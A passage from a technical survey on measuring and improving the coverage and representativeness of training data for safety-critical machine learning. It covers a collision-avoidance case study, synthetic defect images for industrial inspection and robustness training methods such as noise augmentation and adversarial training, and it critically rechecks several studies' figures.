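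For whole datasets, the share of pairs in the rotated images that were new to the network stayed between 5% and 10% while accuracy fell from 95% to 17%. The share of upright pairs missing from the rotated images rose steadily from 4% to 28%. An engineer who had to choose between these measures beforehand would probably have chosen the first, because it is the more natural one, but only the second tracked the fall in accuracy. The correlation disappeared when Cody and colleagues left out the autoencoder factor, because rotation barely affects the other three and coverage can only reflect a shift that changes some recorded factor.

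*Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (Cody and Freeman, 2023) later reported a more general link across six public datasets, but its design makes the result hard to interpret. Cody and Freeman split the test items into correctly classified and misclassified groups, then measured what share of the training combinations each group lacked. At 90% accuracy, the misclassified group is one ninth the size of the other, and a smaller group will lack more combinations even if the errors occur at random. The difference between the groups also grew with accuracy, as it would if group size alone caused it.

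Leaving combinations out on purpose is cleaner because it shows which factors matter for a given model. In the method Lanus and Freeman describe, a team builds one test set that contains every combination, then trains a separate model for each combination, leaving it out of the training data and keeping everything else the same. The team then compares each model's scores on test items with and without the missing combination. On satellite images of aircraft, resolution, type of landscape and hour of day affected both precision (the share of reported aircraft that are real) and recall. Season affected only recall, and the camera's angle affected neither. Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in slides that share their title with the paper on rotated digits, list 15 significance tests from this experiment. Only the effects of landscape and hour of day would remain significant after a strict correction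 for the number of tests.

Checking only whether a combination is present also ignores how often it occurs. A fault in ordinary software usually appears whenever certain inputs are combined, so one test is enough to reveal it. A model, however, learns from repetition, and Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out that one example may not influence it at all. In their pilot study, which used classical algorithms and one dataset, uneven frequencies sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and more data did not always help. A team should therefore set a minimum count for each combination, but will have to find that number by experiment. Coverage seems useful for deciding what to photograph next, but it seems to predict accuracy poorly.

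### Completeness in a collision-avoidance system

Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, set a stricter standard than pairs. They work at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), and their method requires data in every full combination of bins. To keep the number within reach, it first removes combinations that cannot occur or cannot matter:

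1. Merge related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, after checking that the merger hides no difference that affects safety.
2. Work out how the remaining parameters depend on each other. Some dependencies follow from physics, while others have to come from data.
3. Remove combinations that are physically impossible or not critical. Removing combinations merely because they are improbable needs the consent of the certification authority.
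4. Divide each parameter into bins, with finer bins where the parameter matters more for safety.
5. Divide the number of filled combinations by the number required. If the result is below 1, list the missing combinations, simulate them and count again.

The case study is VerticalCAS, a system that advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft, the intruder, comes close. Its five inputs make up the ODD. The team had nothing to merge in the first step and gave every parameter bins of constant width.

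| Parameter | Range | Bins | Bins after simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advisory | 9 values | 9 | 1 |

Simplifying the bins cuts the number of combinations from 55,296,000 to 192,000, a reduction of 99.7%. This step accounts for almost all of the reduction in the study, but it is also the weakest step. Stefani and colleagues reduced the intruder's vertical rate to one bin because every intruder in their simulations flew level, but a climbing intruder is clearly relevant to safety. They dropped the previous advisory because it does not describe the encounter's geometry. It is still an input to the system, so an error that appears only after a particular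 advisory could go unnoticed. Their claim to preserve every safety-relevant combination can at best apply to the later steps.

The next reduction has a proper derivation. A conflict means that the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically at the closest approach. The intruder flies level, so only the pilot's own aircraft can close the gap, at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. In τ seconds it can close at most 53.3τ feet. The largest relative altitude from which a conflict is still possible is therefore

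h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ)

With 10 seconds left, the limit is about 633 feet. Two aircraft 1,000 feet apart at that moment cannot get within 100 feet of each other in time, so the method removes that state. With more than about 26 seconds left, the limit exceeds 1,500 feet and removes no states. If the intruder could also climb or descend, the two aircraft's maximum rates would have to be added.

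There are 100 × 60 = 6,000 cells of altitude and time. Applying the limit at the centre of each cell keeps 4,776 of them. The method then removes encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically, which leaves 16 of the 32 vertical-rate bins for each cell. This gives 4,776 × 16 = 76,416 combinations, exactly the number in the paper. Testing only the centres removes slightly too many cells, though, because nearly 70 of the removed cells straddle the limit and are still partly reachable. Keeping them would add about 1,100 combinations, or 1.4%.

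Removing the diverging encounters is more questionable. An aircraft that is 300 feet below the intruder and descending is safe as long as it keeps descending. With 40 seconds left, a wrong advisory to climb could send it into the intruder's path. A test set without such states cannot show whether the system ever issues that advisory.

Stefani and colleagues then checked 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. The rows covered 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations (3.36%), but more than two thirds of these were combinations that the constraints had removed. Of the 76,416 combinations that remained after the constraints, the rows covered 2,001 (2.62%). Low coverage was to be expected because the simulations had a different purpose, but the result shows that a dataset can have many rows and still be far from complete. The method also listed the 74,415 missing combinations, which engineers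 can then simulate.

The coverage percentage depends heavily on the bins. Halving the width of each bin in the three remaining parameters would raise the number of combinations from 192,000 to 1,536,000, and the same rows would fill a much smaller share of them. Counting only pairs of bins would reduce the requirement to 11,120. A coverage figure therefore means little without the bin widths and the reason for choosing them. For altitude, the bins are 30 feet high, slightly less than the height of an Airbus A320.

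The method also requires parameters that have a natural order or that engineers can convert to an ordered scale, such as time of day to brightness. This limits its use in factories, where parameters such as steel grade and supplier usually have no such order. Counting pairs doesn't require an order, so a plant could use physical constraints where it has formulas and pairwise coverage for the rest.

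### Checking the proportions

A dataset can fill every bin and still contain the conditions in the wrong proportions. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, a companion study from DLR, addresses representativeness by comparing the distribution of each parameter with a target. The earlier checks on the runway dataset LARD did not use a target.

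Engineers should take the target from real operating data if they have any. Otherwise they should use, in order of preference, a representative simulation, a physically reasonable assumption, or expert knowledge or an existing standard. If none of these is available, they should flag the parameter as undefined. They should also document the reason for each choice. The case study team relied on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions. It assumed a normal distribution for the aircraft's own vertical rate, because aircraft spend little time in extreme climbs or descents. It assumed a uniform distribution for the time to closest approach, because that time counts down steadily while the recorder takes samples at fixed intervals.

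The first candidate for the comparison was the chi-squared test. With n rows, O_i of them in bin i, and a target share of p_i for that bin,

χ² = Σ (O_i − n p_i)² / (n p_i)

A large χ² means the data would be unlikely if they came from the target distribution. But χ² grows in proportion to n when the shares stay the same. Suppose the target is half day shift and half night shift, and the data are 51% day and 49% night. With 1,000 rows, χ² is 0.4, far below the usual limit of 3.84 for two bins. With 1.97 million rows, it is 788, and the test rejects a dataset that engineers would accept. In the DLR study, the test rejected the time to closest approach at every number of bins, although the data were almost perfectly uniform.

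The test correctly detects that 51% differs from 50%, but it only checks whether a difference exists, and engineers need to know how large it is. It also assumes that rows are independent, but successive moments of the same simulated flight are correlated.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the size of the difference. With P as the target and Q as the data,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P_i ln(P_i / Q_i)

The measure is 0 when the dataset matches the target and grows mainly where the dataset lacks data that the target includes. In the study, a value below 0.05 is "Excellent" and a value of 0.50 or more is "Fail", with three grades in between. EASA sets no thresholds, so these are the team's own guidance.

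An empty bin would make the divergence infinite, so the study sets the share of each empty bin to a floor of 10⁻⁶. One empty bin with a target share of 0.01 then adds 0.01 × ln(0.01/10⁻⁶), or about 0.09, which is enough on its own to rule out a rating of "Excellent". With a floor of 10⁻⁹ the same bin would add 0.16, and with 10⁻⁴ only 0.05. The study documents its floor, so the results are repeatable, but the rating of a parameter with empty bins partly reflects an arbitrary constant.

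The second measure is Cramér's V, which removes the effect of sample size from χ²:

V = √(χ²/n)

In the shift example, V is 0.02 regardless of the number of rows. Here the thresholds are 0.10 for "Excellent" and 0.40 for "Fail". The table gives the study's results for the vertical system and a similar horizontal one. The last column is a recalculation, explained below the table.

| Parameter | Bins filled | Divergence | V as printed | V × √(bins − 1) |
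|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.0382 (Fail) | 0.1682 (Good) | 1.67 (Fail) |
| Own vertical rate | 64.35% | 1.5507 (Fail) | 0.2357 (Moderate) | 2.35 (Fail) |
| Time to closest approach (vertical) | 100% | 0.0002 (Excellent) | 0.0013 (Excellent) | 0.01 (Excellent) |
| Range to intruder | 100% | 0.0236 (Excellent) | 0.0212 (Excellent) | 0.21 (Moderate) |
| Bearing | 99.41% | 1.1164 (Fail) | 0.2782 (Moderate) | 2.77 (Fail) |
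| Relative heading | 95.29% | 1.1599 (Fail) | 0.5563 (Fail) | 5.54 (Fail) |
| Intruder speed | 100% | 0.0444 (Excellent) | 0.0202 (Excellent) | 0.09 (Excellent) |
| Time to closest approach (horizontal) | 100% | 0.0019 (Excellent) | 0.0060 (Excellent) | 0.06 (Excellent) |

The printed values of V do not fit the study's formula. When Q is close to P, expanding the logarithm gives D ≈ ½ Σ (Q_i − P_i)²/P_i. The sum is χ²/n, so D ≈ V²/2 and V ≈ √(2D). In the shift example, D is 0.0002 and V is 0.02, which agrees with this approximation. For the range to the intruder, D is 0.0236, so V should be roughly 0.22, about ten times the printed 0.0212.

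A likely explanation is that the software also divided by √(bins − 1), which is 9.95 for 100 bins. That would turn 0.217 into 0.0218 for the range, and 0.062 into 0.0062 for the horizontal time to closest approach, both close to the printed figures. The study's discussion section also mentions dividing by the degrees of freedom, which equal the number of bins minus one. But this doesn't explain the figure for the intruder's speed, which has 20 bins and should then have come out at about 0.07 instead of 0.0202. The bin counts are doubtful too, since no whole number of filled bins out of 100 gives 89.65%.

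If the explanation is right, undoing the division lowers the range's rating on V from "Excellent" to "Moderate", and altitude, own vertical rate and bearing all fail. The study attributes the milder ratings of those three parameters on V to empty bins, which inflate the divergence but not V, and uses the disagreement to argue for reporting both measures. With the corrected values, the two measures agree about these three parameters and disagree about the range. The thresholds themselves cause some disagreement, because a divergence of 0.05, the upper limit of "Excellent", corresponds to a V of about 0.32, which counts as "Poor". A team that wants to use both measures should recompute V and choose matching thresholds.

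The relative altitude fails on divergence under either reading, but the target distribution may be wrong. The recorded altitudes cluster within 500 feet of zero, while the assumed normal distribution spreads over the whole range of ±2,800 feet. According to the study, realistic encounters also cluster at small altitude differences. So the "Fail" partly reflects a poor guess about real traffic, and determining how much would require real traffic data. The parameter would fail the study's full criterion anyway, because every bin must contain data before the comparison counts.

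Checking one parameter at a time also doesn't show whether the dataset has the right combinations of values. The steel plant's dataset could have the expected share of images for each grade, camera and lighting state but no image of grade A taken with camera 2.

### Hulls, spheres, densities and learned features

Other measures, such as the convex hull, avoid bins. The hull gives a clear boundary but, as Christensen and colleagues showed, counts empty regions inside it as covered. A new sample inside the hull therefore doesn't change the result, even if it fills an empty region. Computing the hull also becomes impractical with many parameters.

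A second approach puts a sphere around each sample and measures the total volume covered. The result depends on the radius. If the parts of the spheres outside the range count, samples at 0, 5 and 10 on a parameter that runs from 0 to 10 cover 30% of the range with a radius of 0.5 and 150% with a radius of 2.5. Stefani and colleagues report that Hirschle and colleagues compared these measures and preferred kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each sample and adds the bumps up. This method scales better and shows where data are sparse. The user still has to choose the width of the bumps, and a smooth estimate can hide a narrow gap, so the method is better suited to deciding where to collect data than to proving that nothing is missing.

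All these measures use the parameters that engineers recorded. A network may represent two very different inputs almost identically, or two similar inputs very differently, so covering the inputs evenly does not guarantee covering the network's learned features evenly. Coverage can be measured on those features instead, but the evidence for this approach is mixed. Cody and colleagues report that Li and colleagues found no correlation between coverage of a network's neurons and its errors on natural inputs. Cody and colleagues present their own results on rotated digits as a refutation, but those results concern factors of the data rather than neurons, so they do not refute the finding.

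Cody and Freeman tried features learned by algorithms that move items of different classes further apart. The learned features separated correct from incorrect predictions better than the original ones in 10 of 18 combinations of dataset and t, and worse in 3. This probably overstates the benefit, because they picked the best of three algorithms for each combination. The algorithms had also used the labels of all the data, including the test items, so information from the test data leaked into training.

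EASA commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP, to find out which measures work on aviation data. The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) draws on more than 80 references and on experiments with collision avoidance tables, photographs of aircraft damage and recordings of air traffic control. The team tried off-the-shelf tools as well as measures based on entropy, principal components and neuron coverage. It dismissed few of them and called the results encouraging, but found none sufficient alone. Most tools were not designed to measure completeness or representativeness, and experts had to interpret their "fuzzy" output. Measures on learned features gave no helpful results for speech.

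The consortium attributes this difficulty to the fact that an objective estimate requires knowing the exact extent and distribution of what the data should represent, which a team still collecting data rarely knows. It recommends starting from the ODD, then using the trained model's errors to correct the dataset. It also describes a trade-off between the two goals, because a model needs extra examples of rare cases to learn them, and adding these distorts the proportions. The same problem affects the DLR methods, since filling all 74,415 missing combinations would move the data away from any realistic target. The simplest solution is to set different proportions for training and test data, as in the 2020 guidelines from Cappi and colleagues.

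### A filled bin is not a pass

In the DLR method, a combination counts as covered once a single data point falls into it. The method calculates coverage from the inputs alone, so even a system that always advised the pilot to climb could have 100% coverage. Stefani and colleagues say that coverage is necessary but not sufficient for safety. They cite an older model from software testing, in which a test reveals a fault only if it runs the faulty part, the fault corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches the output. Covering a combination meets only the first of these conditions.

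Even a correct answer in every bin would be weak evidence. A model that fails in 10% of the situations within a bin will still pass a single test there nine times out of ten. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in one bin is below 5%, engineers need 59 independent tests without a failure, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Covering all 76,416 combinations this way would take about 4.5 million simulated encounters. Few teams can run that many, so it makes sense to use one test per bin to find gaps and save the repeated tests for the conditions where an error would do the most harm.

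## Collecting and generating the missing data

A team turns a list of coverage gaps into a collection plan by deciding which gaps matter, how many examples each needs and where those examples will come from. The team can record missing cases on real equipment, simulate them, or generate them with an image model. It can also change the equipment so that some cases no longer occur.

### From a list of gaps to a plan

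One new photograph can fill more than one gap in a dataset. The steel plant's dataset lacked 8 of its 16 pairs of conditions, and four photographs are enough to supply them: grade B with camera 1 in daylight, grade A with camera 2 in daylight, grade B with camera 2 under lamps, and grade A with camera 1 under both kinds of light at once. Three photographs would not be enough, because no single photograph can contain more than two of the missing pairs.

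Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018) prove in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset* that finding the smallest set of new items that fills the gaps is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. They instead use a greedy method that repeatedly picks the item that fills the most remaining gaps. To keep the list short, they report only the most general gaps. If no photograph shows grade A with camera 2, they do not list that gap again for each lighting state. An expert then removes combinations that cannot occur.

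Asudeh and colleagues also require a minimum number of examples per combination, and mention about 30 as a rule of thumb from statistics. With 30 per combination, the steel plant needs 120 photographs instead of four. A model would learn little from thirty pictures of the same sheet taken on the same afternoon, so the plan should also specify different sheets and days.

Engineers can schedule recordings of some conditions but have to wait for others to occur. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026), a guide to recording street scenes, suggests using weather services to choose recording days, but notes that temporary roadworks and interactions between road users are hard to plan. In a factory, engineers can schedule recordings with different lighting and camera positions, but staff have to save cracked castings as they appear. *Physical AI* (2026) advises defining failure categories before collection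 starts. Otherwise, different staff may label the same borderline scratch differently.

### When to record, simulate or generate

The cheapest option is to relabel or combine existing data. According to *Creating Impactful Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2026), only recording and synthesis produce new data, and only recording produces new real data, but it requires hardware, software and labelling. Recording is still the obvious choice for conditions that staff can arrange in an afternoon, such as swapping the steel plant's cameras. Synthetic data make more sense for cases that are rare, dangerous or very hard to label.

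Sinha, Kühn and Weinmann (2026), in *Curating Synthetic Data for Task-Specific Visual Perception*, compare three ways of making synthetic images:

| Method | What it needs | Labels | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendering a 3D scene | 3D models and descriptions of materials | Exact | Computing time; shows only the variation someone modelled |
| Simulating a physical effect on real images | A mathematical model of the effect | Exact | Omits anything the model leaves out |
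| Generative AI | A small set of labelled real examples | Approximate | Invented details and inaccurate labels |

Rendering suits parts that already have a computer-aided design (CAD) model, especially if the label is a 3D position and orientation, which nobody can draw accurately by hand. Simulating an effect works well when engineers understand its cause. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a green dye that bleeds across old colour photographs. Adding a simulated stain to an intact area produces clean and damaged versions of the same area. Generative AI can help when there is no 3D model but the plant has kept some examples of real defects.

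### A warehouse study that began with the camera

A team can also shorten the list of gaps by controlling what the camera sees. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Computer Vision Model Generalization in Warehouse Facilities*, tried this at Amazon on lifts that carry goods between floors. The lifts hold the goods on forks, and the model had to detect forks with abnormally spaced tines (prongs). Usually, a team mounts cameras, collects and labels images, and trains a model at every warehouse. Liu and colleagues wanted to label and train once, in a laboratory, and then use the model at two working warehouses, Facility A and Facility B.

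They changed data collection in two main ways. First, they compared camera views in the laboratory and rejected those that showed several forks and a lot of background. They chose a view straight at one fork, with the lift wall behind it, because that wall is likely to look similar in other buildings. Second, they added software that monitors a small area of the video and takes a picture when a passing fork changes it, so the fork is always in about the same place. The training images showed forks from various angles, but in use the model received only these standardised pictures.

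Facility B had two lifts side by side. The lowest fork position on one was about a metre above the floor, too high for the floor-mounted camera, and maintenance work could also endanger equipment there. The team mounted the camera near the existing security cameras and moved the trigger area to match. Two forks now appeared in each picture, so the software needed an extra step to separate them.

The team trained three detectors on 5,866 laboratory images and tested them on 1,467 others, then on 1,089 images from Facility B. The laboratory score is the mean average precision for finding the parts of the fork. The false alarm rate is the share of normal forks that the system classified as abnormal.

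| Detector | Laboratory score | False alarm rate at Facility B |
|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 94.9% | 36.64% |
| RTMDet | 95.3% | 96.79% |
| Grounding DINO | 96.1% | 6.61% |

Grounding DINO's result is promising for a site with no images in the training data. But the false alarm rate and the accuracy add up to exactly 100% for every detector, so the test apparently contained only normal forks. Never raising an alarm would have given 100% accuracy. The study therefore doesn't show how many damaged forks the system would find at a new site.

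It also does not show how much the camera and trigger helped, because there was no comparison at Facility B without them. The choice of model clearly mattered too, since the largest measured difference is between models that received the same images. Liu and colleagues attribute Grounding DINO's advantage to its transformer backbone, the part of the network that extracts features, but a comparison of one transformer with two convolutional networks is weak evidence for that. The more useful finding is that three detectors within 1.2 points of each other in the laboratory differed by 90 points on site.

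Liu and colleagues also propose reporting a fork as abnormal only after two alarms, which they say would in theory cut false alarms to zero. This would not work as described. The 1,089 predictions came from 20 forks, about 54 per fork, and included 72 false alarms, or 3.6 per fork. Even if errors were independent, a normal fork would get at least two alarms in 54 pictures about 88% of the time. Requiring alarms in most of a fork's pictures would be safer, provided the errors don't keep recurring on the same forks.

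The approach failed at Facility A because wiring blocked the floor position, and a fisheye camera could not capture the whole fork even after software corrected the distortion. The far parts also appeared against such varied backgrounds that the team estimated it would need more than 100,000 training images. Redesigning data collection seems well worth trying before anything more elaborate, but it requires a suitable place to mount the camera.

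### Generating defects from a written description

Some defects are too rare to photograph in useful numbers, even with a well-placed camera. Efe and Temizel (2026), in *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies*, generate examples of logical anomalies, which are missing, extra or wrongly combined parts. They used MVTec LOCO, a public benchmark with five kinds of product, including a box of pushpins and a bottle of juice. Their method needs normal images but no real anomalies:

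1. A person writes a short description of a correct product. The pushpin box, for example, has 15 compartments with exactly one pushpin in each.
2. A language model, GPT-5, proposes 20 ways to break the rules and writes an editing instruction for each, such as adding a second pushpin to one compartment. A person checks the list.
3. An image editor, Gemini 3 Pro Image, applies one instruction to each normal image.
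4. People review the edited images with the help of a vision-language model and discard failed edits. They kept 1,463 of 1,778 training edits (82%), ranging from 72% for bags of screws to 98% for juice bottles. Types with too few valid images were dropped as classes, which left 91 of 100.
5. A clustering algorithm looks for distinct variants among the normal images, such as cherry, orange and banana juice. With all the juices in one class, a classifier might accept a cherry label on orange juice because it had seen both as normal.
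6. A classifier learns to tell the normal variants and the types of anomaly apart.

The anomaly score of an image x is

s(x) = 1 − Σ_{k∈G} p_k(x)

where G is the set of normal variants and p_k(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to variant k. If the normal variants together get a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.2.

Efe and Temizel tested the classifier on 575 normal and 561 anomalous real images. In the disturbed test, they randomly left each image unchanged, darkened it by 20%, 40% or 60%, or shrank it by 5%, 10% or 15% and filled in the border. None of these changes adds or removes a part. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random anomalous image scores higher than a random normal one, so guessing gives 50%. CSAD and SALAD are two leading detectors that score an image at least partly by its distance from normal training images.

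| Detector | Clean images | Average over single disturbances | Mixed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efe and Temizel, full training | 94.9% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Efe and Temizel, control | 93.2% | 92.8% | 92.5% |
| CSAD | 97.7% | 75.0% | 68.1% |
| SALAD | 96.4% | 85.6% | 62.3% |

The middle column helps explain the failures. SALAD still ranks images fairly well when they all have the same disturbance, but its scores shift between conditions, so no single threshold works for all of them. A separate threshold for each lighting condition would recover much of its loss. For CSAD, most of the loss occurs within a single condition, so new thresholds would help less.

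The full training used augmentation, meaning altered copies of the training images, with the same ranges of brightness and zoom as the test, so its 94.1% could simply reflect training on the test's disturbances. As a control, Efe and Temizel trained a second classifier without any brightness or zoom changes. It lost only 0.7 points, which is good evidence that the robustness does not depend on training with those disturbances.

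It is weaker evidence that the generated images are responsible. The control was still trained with blur and noise, and it started from a large pretrained network that may already be robust. Efe and Temizel did not compare their edits with simpler ones, such as pasting in parts from other images, or report separate results for real anomalies outside the generated types. The test also did not simulate the sensor noise and uneven light found in real dim images. CSAD would probably still be the better choice on a line with tightly controlled lighting.

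### Mixing synthetic and real defects

Real defects accumulate once a production line is running, so a plant can start with synthetic ones and add real ones later. Krassnig and Gruber (2025), in *ISP-AD*, tested this on screen-printed decorative car parts. Their dataset contains 312,674 fault-free image patches, 245,664 with synthetic defects and only 711 with real ones. The synthetic defects come from an algorithm that draws random dots and threads and needs no real examples.

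During training, half of the patches were fault-free and half had synthetic defects. The software then replaced each patch with a probability of 1/32, so that about four patches per batch of 128 showed real defects. This kept the few real defects from dominating the training. The table gives results for two of the three lighting set-ups. Darkfield lighting comes in at an angle, and brightfield lighting reflects directly into the camera.

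| Real defects available | Darkfield: missed, of 95 | Darkfield: false alarms, of 1,470 | Brightfield: missed, of 74 | Brightfield: false alarms, of 1,916 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 11 | 28 | 11 |
| 10 (darkfield) or 9 (brightfield) | 15 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 172 (darkfield) or 146 (brightfield) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Nine real defects made such a difference in brightfield because the algorithm could not imitate marks left by the squeegee. Of the 28 defects missed after purely synthetic training, 23 covered large areas. Adding nine real large-area defects cut the misses to 6, while nine small, dot-like ones cut them only to 25. The review *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (2026) describes the general problem as a gap between what people assume a defect looks like and what production eventually creates. A plant should therefore save real examples of the defects its generator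 cannot make, even if it has very few.

The synthetic defects helped most when real ones were scarce. Krassnig and Gruber report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance. In darkfield, adding synthetic defects raised it from 0.70 to 0.91 with ten real defects, and from 0.91 to 0.96 with all 172. In brightfield, however, once about 36 real defects were available, training on them alone gave a coefficient above 0.98, slightly better than the 0.96 to 0.97 from training on both real and synthetic defects.

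These scores are probably too high. There was no separate validation set, so Krassnig and Gruber used the test set to choose both the model and the decision threshold, which leaked information from the test data into model selection. They also used a single random selection of defects, and a difference of 0.01 or 0.02 corresponds to only a few patches. These problems are less likely to explain the large gains from the first nine or ten real defects.

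### How far synthetic data differ from real data

Synthetic data can introduce their own distribution shift. In *SynthRender and I-AsSET*, Araya-Martinez, Tom and colleagues (2026) measured this shift for 32 small industrial parts, such as screws and washers. They trained detectors on rendered images and tested them on 508 real photographs. Their two best versions both scored 99.3% on held-out rendered images, but 95.1% and 92.5% on the real photographs. On a stricter measure of how well each bounding box fits, the scores fell from 97.2% on rendered images to 82.9% on real ones for the first version, and from 96.3% to 80.3% for the second.

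A synthetic validation set can therefore hide both the size of the loss and which model is better. Efe and Temizel had the same problem. Their classifier quickly reached an AUROC of 100% on generated validation images, but 93% to 95% on real clean ones. The test set should consist of real data even when the training data is synthetic.

Making the renderings look more realistic did not reliably improve the results. Araya-Martinez and colleagues got 92.5% with hand-made surface textures and 95.1% with random ones. Textures scanned from real parts gave 86.6%, while random textures on the same scanned shapes gave 92.8%, probably because the scans had captured the shadows and lighting of one room. A realistic background made almost no difference. A physics simulation that let the parts fall into natural positions helped most.

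A few real images closed most of the gap. Adding one to the training set raised the better version from 95.1% to 97.1%, and adding ten raised it to 98.8%. Labeling even a few images takes work, because a single photograph in this dataset can show up to 64 parts, each of which needs a label.

The gap is much wider for surface defects. *SynSur* (Kühn, Pommeranz and colleagues, 2026) used a generative model to add pits to images of steel ball screws and scratches to images of phone screens. The table shows average precision on real test images.

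| Training data | Pits, YOLOv26 detector | Pits, LW-DETR detector | Scratches, YOLOv26 detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 0.652 | 0.666 | 0.953 |
| Generated only | 0.393 | 0.456 | 0.500 |
| Half real, half generated | 0.641 | 0.642 | 0.913 |
| All real, plus as many generated | 0.659 | 0.661 | 0.908 |

Generated images alone were a poor substitute for real ones. Adding them to a full set of real images improved results little for pits and worsened them for scratches. Thin scratches were also hard to label automatically, so Kühn and colleagues used the whole edited area as the label, even when the scratch filled only part of it.

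Sinha and colleagues conclude from the pit results that generated images can replace about half of the labelled real ones with little loss in performance. This somewhat overstates the saving, because the generator was itself trained on 100 labelled real defects, apparently drawn from the whole training set. Their results with rendered scratches on a toy car are more encouraging. A detector trained on rendered images plus 10% of the real ones still performed well, and with 50% of the real ones it beat a detector trained on all the real images.

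The objection therefore holds for training on synthetic data alone, at least for defects that are hard to imitate, but it is a poor reason to avoid synthetic data when real examples are scarce. A plant with only a few dozen real defects should probably set some aside for testing before it trains on any, because otherwise it could not tell whether the synthetic ones had helped.

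## Training methods that reduce sensitivity to disturbances

Disturbed training examples are much easier to make than images of rare defects, because a disturbance leaves the correct output unchanged. An engineer can add two degrees to a recorded temperature and keep the old label. Several training methods rely on this to make a model less sensitive to disturbances, while others change the loss, the scaling of the data or the number of models. Unlike adaptation, these methods need no data from the new conditions. Most of them increase computing time, reduce accuracy on clean data, or do both.

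Two thermometers in the same furnace are enough to show how some of these methods differ. Let y be the true temperature in degrees above normal, and r₁ and r₂ the two readings. A linear model estimates y as

ŷ = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

While both thermometers work, r₁ = r₂ = y, and any two weights that add up to 1 give a perfect answer. Ordinary training therefore does not favor weights of 0.5 and 0.5 over weights of 1 and 0. But if the first thermometer reads 2 degrees high, the equal weights give an error of 1 degree, and the weights of 1 and 0 give an error of 2 degrees.

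### Augmentation with simulated faults

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the recorded examples. Augmentation with simulated faults minimises the average loss on altered copies of them:

min_θ (1/n) Σ E_D[L(f_θ(D(x_i)), y_i)]

Here θ stands for the model's weights and D for a randomly chosen disturbance. For each training batch, the software picks a fault, its severity and the affected sensors, then alters the inputs and leaves the labels unchanged. In forecasting, the label is the true future value, so the software must disturb only the history. This adds little computing time, but someone has to choose which faults to simulate and how severe to make them. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) train models on drifts of up to one standard deviation, gain errors of up to a factor of two, clipped readings, and short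 gaps in which the last value repeats.

Augmentation should help most with the disturbances it simulates and others that look like them. It can do harm if the change is strong enough to remove the information the label depends on. For example, heavy blur can remove a fine scratch from an image. If the image is still labeled "defective", it trains the model to report defects on smooth surfaces.

The faults simulated in training should also match the ways the hardware can fail. *Self-Supervised Mask-Aware Transformers for Fault-Tolerant FBG Force Sensing* (2026) describes a force sensor for surgical robots with four optical fibres, each carrying two measuring channels. A broken fibre disables both of its channels, so the training removes these pairs as well as random single channels. The software fills each gap with the channel's average from the training data and indicates to the network which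 readings are missing.

The furnace example shows why that extra information matters. Sensor dropout is a form of augmentation that keeps a random subset of the sensors and sets the others to their average, which is zero here. Suppose training uses the first thermometer alone, the second alone, and both together equally often. The best weights minimise

(1 − w₁)² + (1 − w₂)² + (1 − w₁ − w₂)²

and are 2/3 each. If the furnace is 9 degrees above normal, the model then estimates 12 degrees with both thermometers and 6 with one. A model that knows which readings are missing can use weights of 0.5 when both work and 1 when only one does, and be right every time. A neural network may partly manage without being told, because a long run of exact averages is unusual. A sensor with a small offset gives no such sign.

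### Random noise and worst-case changes

Training with random noise is augmentation in which D adds a fresh random number to every reading. The engineer has to choose only the strength of the noise. If the noise has variance σ² and the true temperature has variance v, the expected squared error in the furnace example is

v(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + σ²(w₁² + w₂²)

For any given sum of the weights, the second term is smallest when they are equal, so training now prefers to use both thermometers. This should help with noise, and also with a fault in one of several sensors that measure nearly the same thing. But the second term also pulls both weights towards zero. If σ² is half of v, the best weights are 0.4 each, and the model estimates 8 degrees when the furnace is 10 above normal, even if both thermometers are perfect. That is the cost in clean accuracy. (Randomised smoothing also uses noise, but adds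 it when the model makes a prediction.)

Adversarial training replaces random changes with the most harmful ones:

min_θ (1/n) Σ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i)

The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no reading may change by more than ε. For a large neural network, finding the exact maximum is rarely practical, so engineers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start with a random change δ₀ whose entries all lie between −ε and ε.
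2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the change. Its sign shows, for each reading, whether a small increase or a small decrease would make the error worse.
3. Move every reading by a step α in the harmful direction, and clip the result to the allowed range: δ_{k+1} = clip(δ_k + α sign(∇_δ L(f_θ(x + δ_k), y)), −ε, ε).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been K steps in all.
5. Update the weights on the disturbed example, with learning rate η: θ ← θ − η ∇_θ L(f_θ(x + δ_K), y).

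Suppose ε = 0.1, α = 0.05, and a reading starts with a change of 0.02. If every increase makes the error worse, the first step raises the change to 0.07 and the second raises it to 0.12, which clipping reduces to 0.10.

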